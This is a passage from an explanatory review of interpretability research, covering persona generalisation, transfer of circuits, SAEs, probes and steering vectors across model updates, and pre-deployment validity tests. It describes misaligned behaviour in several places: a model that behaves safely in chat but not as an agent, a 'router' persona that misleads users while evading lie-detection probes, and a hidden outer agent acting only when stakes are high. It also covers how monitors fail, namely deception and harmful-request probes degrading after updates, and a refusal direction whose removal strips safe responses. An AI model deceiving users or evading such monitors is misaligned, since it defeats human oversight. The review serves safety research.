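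The account can also be too flexible to predict much. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely on chat-like prompts but not on agentic tasks. Marks and colleagues allow the context to affect which persona appears, so their account can fit this result. But someone who had tested the model only in chat would have been wrong about its behaviour as an agent. To predict it correctly, they would have needed to know in advance which persona agentic tasks bring out.

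### How far does a trait spread?

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict whether and how much a trait spreads. They trained five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers from either an "unsafe" persona, which gives dangerous advice, or a "sycophant", which agrees with whatever the user believes. Each training set covered one subject, such as medicine. A judge model then measured how often the persona appeared in answers about that subject and about others, such as DIY.

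Let p_in be the share of answers that show the persona in the training subject, and p_out the share in another subject. The two are related by

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β describes how quickly the persona spreads to the other subject as the model learns it in the training subject. The intercept α sets the rate in the other subject when the rate in the training subject is 50%.

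For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted all five models across many training settings, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Two common ways of restricting how much training changes the weights altered the slope by at most 0.13 in the model where researchers tested them most thoroughly. A developer who uses such settings to stop a persona from spreading will therefore mostly stop the model from learning it.

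To test whether each line could predict results for a new model, the researchers also fitted it on four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for the unsafe persona and 0.94 for the sycophant, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests with the unsafe persona, the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's average.

To see how a prediction works, take Qwen2.5-7B, for which the slope from medicine to cybersecurity is about 0.77. Suppose that an earlier training run produced unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of cybersecurity questions. These starting rates are invented, and they give α = Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.52. If longer training raises the medical rate to 90%, then

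Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ −0.52 + 0.77 × 1.28 = 0.46,

so the line predicts unsafe answers to about 68% of cybersecurity questions.

The predicted rate can be quite different for an unusual model. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. With the same invented starting rates, if 90% of answers about sports are unsafe, a slope of 0.5 predicts that 55% of answers about medicine will be unsafe, while OLMo-3-7B's slope predicts 37%.

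The rates also depend on the judge. Under the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment, 4.3% of a large sample of answers were unsafe, compared with 25.4% under the researchers' own criteria. The slopes remained similar, but a rate predicted under one set of criteria is a poor guide to the rate under another. The test sets contained 85 to 396 prompts, so these lines can't show whether a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A statement of when one of these lines holds would have to specify the persona, the two subjects, the judge and the layers that were trained.

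### Which layers spread the persona?

The choice of which layers to train was the only training choice that clearly changed the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons across models and subjects.

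A lower slope doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore compared runs that had reached nearly the same rate of unsafe answers in the training subject. Training the last layers instead of the first reduced the rate in other subjects by a median of 2 percentage points overall, but by 28 points when at least half the answers in the training subject were unsafe. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

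Steering did not reproduce the pattern. The researchers built a vector for the unsafe persona at each layer of Qwen2.5-14B and added it at different strengths. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers and little in the early or late ones. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that persona vectors act as gateways, which the model must set before later layers commit to a path. This would explain why steering the last layers does little and why training them spreads the persona less. It doesn't explain why training the first layers spreads the persona so well when steering there does little. The difference may arise because trained weights can change each input differently, while steering adds the same vector every time. Whatever the reason, the layer where a persona vector steers best is not a reliable guide to which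 layers a developer should train.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Even a complete description of the Assistant's character might not predict everything the model does. The full post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a range of views on how much of the network's behavior the persona selection model explains. At one end is the view that the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People often picture such a network as a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction. At the other end is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

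| View | What has goals | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outer agent ("shoggoth") | The network itself | On unusual inputs, the model could drop the character and pursue something people find alien |
| Actor | A human-like persona that plays the Assistant | The Assistant could act out of character, but for motives that people would recognise |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between personas | Each passage seems in character, but the choice of characters serves some goal from training |
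| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | The Assistant could be sincerely helpful until the plot turns, as when a good character becomes corrupt |
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Knowing the Assistant is enough, apart from simple filters and mistakes |

The router is a particular problem for lie detection. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching to Bob would give the user a false impression, but neither character would be lying, so a probe for a character's intention to deceive might not detect anything.

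Marks and colleagues describe some experiments, but they don't think the results clearly favour any one view. In one, a user flips a coin to choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it doesn't, and the model continues the *user's* text. In their example, the model wrote the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

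This result is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, in which the network only predicts text and the Assistant's preferences affect only the Assistant's lines. An outer agent that shares those preferences would explain the result, but so would a weaker operating-system view in which the Assistant's traits also affect other text.

The behavior of post-trained models without the usual chat formatting counts against a strong outer agent. Given a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook, much as a model without post-training might. Post-trained models usually show no more sign of goals in such text than pretrained ones do. But an outer agent that acted only when the stakes were high would look the same in this test.

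### What more reinforcement learning might change

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might explain most of what current assistants do. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, reusing a character is an easy way to fit the post-training data, which is mostly conversations in which an assistant behaves as a helpful person would.

Heavier reinforcement learning weakens the first reason, because it gives the model more opportunity to learn something new. Networks trained only with reinforcement learning have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Whether the second reason holds depends on the task. Pretraining text contains many people who write code or give advice, but nobody who runs hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. But that text now also includes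 descriptions of earlier AI assistants, which could give later models a character to reuse even for unfamiliar work.

Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they did not measure this. Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of different methods of increasing a trait, which should be similar if every method selects the same character. The side effects of fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those of system prompts but only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. They consider this a challenge to the strong form of the persona selection model. However, they ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and they rewarded models for showing a trait, whereas most large-scale reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks.

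*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if Claude has a good character now, becoming superintelligent would not lead it to the values that humans would converge on, unless its training worked the way human learning and growth do. Experiments on current models can't settle this, but developers can check whether the persona account is becoming less accurate. At several points during a long reinforcement learning run, they can use the model's apparent character to predict its behaviour in new situations. If reinforcement learning is making the model less persona-like, those predictions should get worse as the run continues.

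## Do findings carry over to larger models or further training?

Most interpretability findings describe a single checkpoint, which is one fixed set of weights, but developers retrain, fine-tune and replace their models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, so changing any of these produces a different model.

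Researchers who study GPT-2 small usually hope to learn about language models in general, as psychologists study a sample of people to learn about others. But nobody has a representative sample of language models, because companies and laboratories built the available ones for their own purposes.

### What would count as the same mechanism?

The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models have the same design and training data, there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 to do the same job in both. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond:

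- **Function:** some component in each model does the same job.
- **Position:** the components are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the model.
- **Development:** they appear after a similar amount of training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott thinks only the first is strictly necessary. How many of the others matter depends on the use. For a general theory of how models copy names, it may be enough that function and relations match, but a developer moving a probe to a new model also needs position and configuration to match.

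Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions differed only in their random seeds. At 16 points in training, the models read a collection of stories, and Trott scored each head h by

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A_h(i, i−1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence.

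In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose higher. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

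This was close to the easiest case for a finding to carry over, because the behaviour was simple and the models shared their training data. If the heads' position varies even here, a claim that names a particular layer probably needs a new test before it is applied to an unrelated model. The study measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output.

### The same algorithm in different heads

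In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. One task was indirect object identification, the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The models were Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main "successor" head, which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this role towards the end of training, as a head in layer 11 was taking it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

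The researchers then checked whether the algorithm for the name task had changed along with the heads. They scored each step of the algorithm by dividing the effect of ablating the heads responsible by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point. For example, if ablating all the earlier heads lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the score is 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

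Some details did vary. Every model with the circuit used duplicate-token heads except the smallest. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped the Pythia models. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. In the task of choosing between "he" and "she", the components sometimes changed considerably late in training.

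This is good evidence that the general algorithm for the name task persists in Pythia models during pretraining. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, because the researchers tracked the algorithm itself only for this one. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, could show different trends. A claim about a particular head holds only under much narrower conditions. A developer monitoring head 6 in layer 4 would have lost the signal at 30 billion tokens without seeing any change in the model's answers.

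### Testing whether two models share an algorithm

Interpreting a large model takes a lot of work, so it would help to know whether it uses the same algorithm as a small one that researchers already understand. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for this that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

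To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then take two variants of one model and one of the other, and check whether the two from the same model have more similar activations than a pair from different models. Activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other and back. If both models use the same algorithm, the same-model pair should be more similar only about half the time.

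Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If variants of the same model are closer in s of the comparisons over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is 1 if they are closer half the time (s/n = 1), 0.4 if they are closer 80% of the time (s/n = 1.6), and 0 if they are always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on six programs they had written that each check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 network variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, so they could not tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

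Sun and Toneva then studied the name task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B.

That conclusion may be right, but the test on language models used Pythia models, which have the same training data and similar designs. Those similarities could make their activations similar even if the models used different algorithms. A better test would compare two models from the same family that use different algorithms. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside each model's circuit, so researchers would still have to search for a circuit in the large model.

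### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

Researchers often train SAEs on base models (models before post-training) and then use them on the chat versions. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models and trained them on the base version of all but one.

SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat version's activations well too. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing activations with one base SAE's reconstructions raised the loss of Gemma-2-2B by 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that base SAEs raised a chat model's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on that chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found much the same in Dream-7B, a diffusion model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, except at the deepest layer. There are other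 exceptions. For example, a base SAE poorly reconstructed the chat activations of the first version of Gemma 2B.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well in both a base model and its chat version even when many of the active features differ. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models from three families. Base SAEs did only 7% to 9% worse on the chat models, and most of the loss came from the switch to chat text, not from the changed weights. On tokens where the two versions' activations differed noticeably, the ratio of features active in both versions to features active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. These SAEs use 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of them were the same.

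Features chosen using a base model can be less effective for controlling refusal in its chat version. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. The two sets shared only five features. They built an approximate refusal direction from each set and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%.

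An auditor looking for refusal features in the base model would therefore have chosen mostly the wrong ones, and would not have found the mistake by checking reconstruction error. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base SAEs and SAEs trained further on chat data had similar overall losses, but the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the base SAEs and 0.98 for the chat-trained ones.

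### Probes that rank well with the wrong threshold

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and the two combined did so in 54%.

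The loss also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still represented the concepts, but in different directions.

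Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained to detect harmful requests in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters worked almost as well on later versions of those models. The later versions were chat models and "distilled" models, which developers had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015.

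A 30° rotation alone would leave cos 30° = 87% of the separation between the two classes along the old direction, which is often enough to rank them. The studies also agree more than their main figures suggest. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos's main test. Tsatsos also chose the best layers for each model, while Duan counted results from six fixed layers.

An update can also make a probe raise many more false alarms at a fixed threshold while barely changing how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. Across 18 tests on 16 such updates, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, but AUROC, which measures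 ranking, changed by no more than 0.006 in any test.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The ranking of prompts stays the same because harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount.

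Scores can also fall, as they did when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. False alarms fell by about 95%, but the probe also caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those ten were among the first nine tests, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. Changes between later stages of post-training were usually small, though differences in prompt format may explain part of the contrast between the earlier and later stages.

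Some repairs don't need new labels. Duan fitted a linear map from the updated activations back to the old ones, which repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70, and a monitor might need to do much better. Shire and Kim reset the probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts, which restored the intended false alarm rate in all nine of their first tests. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe misses still requires labelled examples.

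### Steering vectors after fine-tuning

Steering vectors seem to transfer less completely than probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a linear map fitted on neutral text to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect.

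*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning and swapped them between versions of the same model. In five swaps involving a base model, the swapped vectors produced 28% to 74% of the improvement that the receiving model got from its own vectors.

A steering vector can also have an effect only after fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that made a distilled version of the model backtrack, or reconsider its reasoning. The direction did not have this effect in the base model, so a steering test there would have missed it. As with the refusal features, fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use.

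### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

There is less evidence about mixture-of-experts models. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for every layer of two such models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, so the method can be applied to them, but this doesn't establish whether the features keep their meaning after fine-tuning. Further training could also change which experts handle a token, so a neuron's description might remain accurate even though the neuron is no longer used on the inputs that matter.

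The effects of reinforcement learning have varied widely across studies. Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed, with cosine similarities to the base model of at least 0.9998. Shire and Kim describe a study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which most of the gap between old and newly trained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. However, *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group FAR.AI in which ordinary reinforcement learning on coding cut a deception probe's AUROC on other kinds of data from 0.991 to 0.376.

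These results are compatible if the amount and type of training matter. The deception probe may also have been tracking something whose correlation with deception reversed, as in Jayabahu's game. In either case, the name of the training method does not reliably show whether a probe needs retesting.

### How much was tested on the largest models?

Most measurements of whether findings carry over come from models far smaller than the most capable ones.

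| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads appear at a similar time | Pythia, 14 million to 410 million parameters |
| The algorithm for the name task persists while its heads change | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion |
| Base SAEs reconstruct chat activations, but different features are active | Six pairs, 2 to 9 billion |
| Probes for harmful requests still rank prompts well | Four families, 7 to 32 billion |
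| Old thresholds give the wrong false alarm rate | Models of up to 9 billion |

An exception is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then a leading model, and applied it to post-trained versions. Galichin and colleagues cite it for finding "misaligned persona" features that became stronger after training on harmful data. An SAE trained on a base model can therefore help find features in a large chat model, but this doesn't show how often a given feature will miss instances of its concept. Anthropic's experiments on Claude models were also at large scale, but they mostly used tools built for the model under study.

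Extrapolating from small models could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits in larger Pythia models tended to change less during training, and Cammarata's image models had readable neurons across a wide range of sizes. But the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in long conversations were only slight in the smallest Gemma model, so a developer who tested only that model could have concluded the probe was safe to use.

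## Which tests find the boundary before deployment?

Some of the failures described so far would have been cheap to find in advance. Adding "Mary was happy" to a prompt was enough to show that a circuit's algorithm was incomplete. A developer can look for such failures systematically before relying on an abstraction:

1. Write down the prediction, the error tolerance and the way of choosing test inputs before running the test.
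2. Change one part of the validity condition at a time, such as the language or the length of the conversation.
3. Run the same test on a simple baseline, and on a null model in which a sound method should find nothing.
4. Search for the inputs on which the prediction fails worst.
5. Report where the error passes the tolerance.

The first step keeps researchers from adjusting the claim to fit the results. Psychologists adopted a similar practice, preregistration, after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives.

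The second step is to change one condition at a time, which shows what caused a failure. Suppose a model with the steering vector refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, as required, in conversations of up to five turns, but only 88% at ten turns. The boundary lies between five and ten turns, and the developer can test the lengths in between. If the developer had also switched from English to Welsh, they couldn't tell which change caused the drop. Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that appear only when conditions are combined, though. The vector might work in short Welsh conversations and long English ones but fail in long Welsh ones, so the developer should also test some random combinations.

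### Would the method find something in a random network?

Méloux and colleagues argued in December 2025 that researchers should check whether their interpretability methods also "find" explanations in networks with random weights. They argued that interpretability has problems similar to one that neuroscientists showed in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

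One test is to train the same probes on copies of the model with random weights. Researchers tried this with BERT, an early language model. Linear probes on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than the same probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own vector, so they can learn which words appear in negative reviews.

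The test itself is simple. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 6 of 100 random networks match the real model's score, p is 7/101 = 0.07, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the cut-off, but only if none of them matches the real model's score, which gives p = 1/21 = 0.048.

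A comparison with a randomised model shows different things depending on which parts the researcher randomises. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe could partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the vectors for its name before any layer had processed them (R² of about 0.45). Méloux and colleagues kept these vectors and randomised only the layers, and R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The real model's last layers scored reliably higher than this, so the trained layers do contribute, but much of the geographic information was already in the initial vectors. For a claim that individual neurons are meaningful, a better control is to rotate the activations at random, which scrambles the neurons but preserves all the information a linear probe can use.

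Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating a random network is a minimal requirement. Failing to beat one doesn't mean the information is absent, either. The BERT probe does detect negative reviews, but a developer could probably do the same by counting words.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially for the largest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random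 vector every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random models' features were not wrong. Most of these features responded to one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i,

where q_i is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but in random models it did not. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

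### Can a model's internals predict what it will do on new inputs?

An abstraction is supposed to predict behaviour, so the most direct test is to make predictions about unfamiliar inputs and check them. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. The models could succeed in training with either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, at every position j,

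o(j) ≥ c(j),

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. Strings such as `())(`, which satisfy only the counting rule, then revealed which rule a model had learned.

The researchers used only the familiar kind of string to look for attention heads that treated positions violating the nesting condition differently from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head.

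They also tested predictions on models held out from fitting, and compared the results with a baseline that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small). The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Basis for the prediction | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
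| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models was unnecessary in the easier test and helped only when the training settings were new, which is closer to a developer's situation with a new model. In a second task, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions, and a similar attention head predicted each model's rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

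Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. When the researchers made attention uniform in models with these heads, the models followed the rule *more* closely. On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore be useful for predicting a behaviour without causing it, and an ablation on ordinary inputs can miss effects that appear on unusual ones. Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour they could check, but developers of large models usually have only a few.

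In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each task's inputs in two ways, for example by adding typos or rephrasing the prompt. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable it normally uses to reach the right answer.

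In the task with names, this variable is whether the right name comes first or second. The researchers find the part of the activation that holds it, copy that part from the new prompt into prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and see whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If the copied variable means "first", a prompt that introduces Anna and then Tom should now produce "Anna". With k such prompts, the score is

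score = (number of answers that match the prediction) / k.

A low score suggests the model has not computed the variable properly, so its answer to the new prompt is probably wrong. The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt. For confidence, the table shows the best of the four versions tested.

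| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Names (from another language) | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts (different examples in the prompt) | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam (added distraction) | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 changed settings. The probe scored 0.955 on the price task before the currency format changed, so it would have looked excellent in a test on familiar inputs.

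The advantage was smaller on the exam questions, probably because they cover so many subjects that researchers know little about how the model answers them. The changes were also fairly mild, and the researchers knew in advance what counted as a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that features the model uses were more reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that the model did not rely on. The results are compatible because one study predicted errors within a model and the other predicted differences between models. A developer who only wants a forecast can use either kind of evidence, but one who plans to change the model's behaviour needs to know what causes it.

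### Testing each step of an explanation

A correct prediction doesn't show that every step of an explanation is right. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the steps by replacing everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. In the earlier example of two pairs of shapes, the explanation was that four neurons record only whether the first pair matches. To test this, the researcher runs the network on an input that starts with two pentagons and replaces the four neurons' values with those from a random input that starts with two squares. If the explanation is right, the answer should stay the same, because the first pair matches in both inputs.

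Researchers do this copying for every step of the explanation at once, and they give any part of the model the explanation leaves out values from a completely random input. They then measure how much of its performance the model keeps. The copying is the same operation as the interchange interventions Geiger and colleagues describe, except that here the replacement keeps the variable's value the same instead of changing it.

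An uninformative explanation can pass easily. If the explanation is that the neurons record the exact shapes, the researcher can copy values only between inputs with identical first pairs, so little will change. Scrubbing scores are therefore most useful for comparing explanations that are about equally specific.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction usually compare only final outputs. They propose four tests, called axioms, that also compare intermediate steps. To apply them, a researcher writes the explanation as a program and supplies translations from the network's activations to the program's variables and back.

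| Question | Program performs one step | Program performs every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does its result match the network's? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Does the network give the same answer if it continues from the program's result? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

An explanation passes a test with error ε if the answer is yes for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The right-hand column matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is independently wrong on 5% of inputs, at least one step will be wrong on about 40% of inputs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

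Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.76% accuracy. The task in a 2-SAT problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "a or b" and "b or not c". Each problem had ten conditions and up to five variables, so there were at most 2⁵ = 32 choices. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer each check some of the choices, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

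The program's account of the first layer matched the network on every test problem. But running the rest of the network from the program's version changed about 4.2% of the final answers, because the activations also contain information that the explanation ignores. For the second layer, the researchers compared describing each neuron by a list of the choices that activate it with describing it by a decision tree, which can express more complicated rules.

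| Description | Neuron states that don't match | Final answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of choices | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who checked only the outputs would have preferred the description that predicted the neurons less accurately, because it preserved more of the answers. The translations also affected the result. When the researchers did not make active neurons stronger than the threshold for counting them as active, the lists changed 13.5% of answers and the trees changed 24.9%.

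Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a model that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The explanation's second step always matched the network when states counted as equal if they led to the same answer, but never when states had to agree to one decimal place. Anyone claiming that an explanation's steps are correct therefore has to specify how closely they must match the network.

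### What do 3,000 successes show?

The 2-SAT explanation's first step had no mismatches, but Palumbo and colleagues give its error as 0.0000374 instead of zero, because a test on a limited sample can't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

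If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. A single failure would raise this limit to 0.16%. With about 80,000 test problems and no failures, the limit is 0.00374%. Getting it down to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. If someone later invents a new jailbreak, the failure rate on it could be 100%. Even for prompts drawn in the same way, the limit is much weaker for rare kinds. If 1% of the prompts are in Welsh, the sample contains about 30 of them, and even if the model succeeds on all 30, the limit on its failure rate in Welsh is 9.5%. A developer who cares about Welsh would need a separate sample of Welsh prompts.

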